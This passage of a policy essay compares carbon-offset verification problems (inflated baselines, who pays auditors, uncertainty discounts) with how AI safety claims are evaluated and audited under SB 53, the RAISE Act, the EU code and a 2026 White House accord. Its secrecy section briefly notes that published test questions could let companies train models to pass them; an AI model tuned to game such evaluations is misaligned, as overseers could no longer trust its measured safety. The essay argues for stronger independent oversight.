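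TREES, a standard run by Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART), avoids most of this problem by crediting governments for whole countries or large regions. Governments can't enrol only the forest least at risk, and clearing that moves from one place to another within the border cancels out. The usual baseline is the average of the previous five years, so if crop prices fall and farmers clear less land, the government earns credits for the reduced clearing. Governments also choose when to join, and they can earn more credits by joining just after five years of unusually heavy clearing, when their baseline is high. Countries with a lot of forest and little clearing can add an allowance to their past average, and Guyana used this provision to receive the first TREES credits in 2022.

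Neither reform changes who pays the auditor. Giles and Coglianese accept that Verra's new methods may improve credits, but point out that developers still select and pay the firms that check them. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* also reports major delays to the new system, and suggests they may come from concern about getting the rules right.

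Swinfield and colleagues call independent assessment and tighter rules "critical" but insufficient. They want registries to issue credits only after an ex post evaluation, which would remove the forecast and the excess credits it caused. This would not remove hidden differences between the project and the comparison land, or settle who chooses the method. Developers would also have to pay for years of protection before they knew how many credits they had earned.

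Ex post certification can also inflate claims through chance, even when the evaluators are unbiased. Suppose ten projects have no effect, but five each appear to have saved 100 hectares and the other five each appear to have lost 100. The average is correctly zero. But if the registry credits the apparent savings and ignores the apparent losses, it issues credits for 500 hectares that nobody saved. To prevent this, it could make developers subtract apparent losses from later savings.

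### Discounts for uncertainty

Many carbon standards, TREES among them, deduct some credits when an estimate is uncertain. A simple version is

credited saving = estimated saving − k × standard error

where a larger *k* is more cautious. If a developer estimates a saving of 60 hectares with a standard error of 10, and *k* is 1, the registry credits 50. That helps when the error comes from blurry satellite images or small samples. It does little if the baseline is wrong, because the standard error usually leaves that out. If the true saving was 15 hectares, the developer still gets more than three times too much.

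A flat cut large enough to offset bad baselines would also penalize the few developers whose claims were accurate. To cancel an over-crediting ratio of 10.7, a registry would have to remove 91% of every developer's credits (1 − 1/10.7).

*An alternative way to mitigate non-additionality risks of carbon offsets* (Ruan, Fankhauser and colleagues, 2025) proposes discounting credits at a rate that varies with the type of project and the country. Regulators would accept all wind farms of an eligible type, without judging whether each one needed the money. If about half of such farms would have gone ahead anyway, regulators might issue five credits for every ten tonnes claimed. In a simulation based on 1,614 Chinese wind projects, this raised real reductions by about 10,000 tonnes per project each year and cut the value of credits sold by about $486,000. It did better than case-by-case approval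 in most scenarios, but generally not when regulators were accurate and unbiased and the discount was badly set.

The discount's weakness is that it changes who applies. Suppose 100 wind farms each claim 1,000 tonnes, and 50 of the farms need the credits. At half credit, the regulator issues 50,000 credits for 50,000 real tonnes, which is right if every farm stays. If 20 of the farms that need the money drop out because half credit is too little, the regulator issues 40,000 credits for 30,000 real tonnes. Lowering the rate to 37.5% would correct this for the remaining farms, but then more of those that need the money would leave, while the other 50 would stay for any payment that covered their paperwork.

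Ruan and colleagues include such departures in their simulation and still find a benefit. But they assumed, based on evidence from India, that half the Chinese wind farms were additional. Probst and colleagues estimate that none of the Chinese wind credits were additional, and if they are right, no discount short of 100% is enough. A discount moves the argument from each project's baseline to one number for the whole class. Outsiders can check one number more easily, but more people have a reason to lobby over it.

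### Whether offsets can be repaired

Swinfield and colleagues think forest credits are worth saving. In the Cambridge summary, they recommend issuing far fewer credits at a higher price. If registries had issued one credit for every 10.7 they actually issued, developers would have needed 10.7 times the price per credit to earn the same money.

Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025), in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, are much less hopeful. Their review in an Annual Reviews journal covers offsets of all kinds. Renewable Matter quotes its conclusion, which describes "systemic problems with deep roots that cannot be solved by incremental changes". *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (2025), from the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment, reports that the three researchers want to phase out most credits, except those for permanently removing carbon dioxide from the air. Barbara Haya of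 the Berkeley Carbon Trading Project told Energy Monitor that she was having the same conversations about quality as 20 years earlier.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Swinfield and colleagues describe ex post certification as necessary, which doesn't imply that it is sufficient. The abstract of *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* calls the quality problems of many popular project types intractable, but it also recommends rules to find and fund the relatively few types that work. For conservation, it suggests "contribution claims", in which a company says it paid to protect a forest but doesn't subtract anything from its own emissions. An inflated baseline would then waste some of the company's money but wouldn't justify any emissions.

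Swinfield's side and Romm's differ mainly over whether the market would ever adopt the better method. The evidence favours Swinfield's side on the method itself, since ex post estimates did far better than forecasts on the placebo sites. But Romm's side has the stronger case on adoption, because developers, registries, auditors and buyers all gain from plentiful cheap credits, and decades of scandals have not changed who pays the auditors. I expect ex post certification to work where a government imposes it, and to struggle where sellers can switch to a less strict registry.

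### Who decides for AI

An AI company usually makes all the choices behind its own safety claims. For the 95% figure, Anthropic decided which model to compare with, which attacks to run, how to grade the answers and whether to publish. It published enough for outsiders to recalculate how much credit the safety measure deserves using other baselines. But no rule required it to choose a comparison a sceptic would have chosen.

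Government testers take over some of these choices. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Next Web. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so testers can look for dangerous abilities. Such a version is also the natural baseline for judging the safeguards, but the developer prepares it. If removing the safeguards damages the model, testers will underestimate both the model's danger and the safeguards' effect. They would need to check for such damage and also test the version customers get.

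Often yet another party decides what gets published. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House reviewed its model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not release it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Tech Policy Press had argued that a review designed with the companies under review isn't independent, and that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. The Gujarat results give some support to the second point, because the factories that cut their pollution most had the most to fear from an honest report.

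### What the rules require

| Rule | Legal force | Outside checking | Rule about comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Companies disclose how far outsiders took part, but need not hire any | Leaves out information available from sources other than AI models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Disclosure, much as in California | No required baseline for safeguard claims |
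| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a recognized way to comply with the AI Act | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Allows comparison with an earlier model that passed |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An external auditor | None in the published commitments |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarize the results for each new frontier model. Its definition of catastrophic risk comes closest to setting a baseline, because it excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A company can therefore argue that its chatbot's weapons advice was already available in a library, but not that a rival chatbot gives the same advice. But the law doesn't require a control group to measure how much the library would have helped, and it has no equivalent rule for claims about what a safeguard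 prevents.

The RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress write these laws and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then bar states from going further. If Congress copied them unchanged, federal law would not address baselines either.

Under the EU code, companies should use independent evaluators for models that could cause large-scale harm. A company can skip this if the new model is at least about as safe as an earlier one that went through the full process, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The first exception makes the older model the baseline, so the company has to show that the danger hasn't grown but doesn't have to show how great it already was.

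Six companies signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee. The accord creates no legal duties, and President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the government's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

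The companies have since agreed to some dates. By December 31, 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. Each company also "will aim to have" its board committee meet by that day, according to wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

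Under the accord, auditors assess whether the controls are working. That could mean confirming that a filter is switched on and behaves as the company intended, which is what carbon auditors say they do for baselines. It could also mean measuring how much harm the filter prevents, which needs a comparison. The companies could settle this in January by requiring, in their minimum standards, a named comparison model and results with and without each safeguard. Each company currently hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

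### Secrecy, delay and scarce experts

A Gujarat-style system for AI would have companies pay into a common fund, let someone else assign the auditors, and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. This would be easier for some claims than for others. A second team can cheaply repeat the same attacks on the same frozen model with a filter on and off, but repeating the laboratory trial of novices would cost another $1.9 million and perhaps take another year.

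Secrecy is partly justified because a published list of dangerous test questions would help attackers, and companies could train their models to pass it. But outsiders discovered the excess in forest credits because they could read the project documents and get satellite images, and they have no comparable record of what people do with chatbots. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the questions secret but publish which models the testers used, how many attempts they made, and the success rate with and without the safeguard, since none of that would help someone build a weapon.

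If a company waits for a long trial before releasing a model, people go without whatever good the model does, but if it releases the model first, the trial may reveal a danger too late. A government can force a pause. Fortune reports that in June 2026 US officials used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 effectively off the market, and worked with the company on security before the models returned. For most releases, it would make more sense for outsiders to repeat only the quick tests before release.

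The shortage of experts may be the hardest problem to solve. The EU code's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator suggests that its drafters expected this shortage. Many people with the right skills work, or used to work, for the companies they would have to check. The White House chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the US testing centre and pushed him out after four days, according to The Next Web. Public funding makes testers independent of the companies, but they still depend on the officials who appoint them.

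Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Six AI companies hiring in the same month from a much smaller pool will probably share some auditors, who will hope for more work from all of them. Random assignment would still prevent a company from choosing the most lenient auditor, but it would do less to prevent an auditor from being lenient with every company. Somebody would therefore also have to repeat the auditors' tests.
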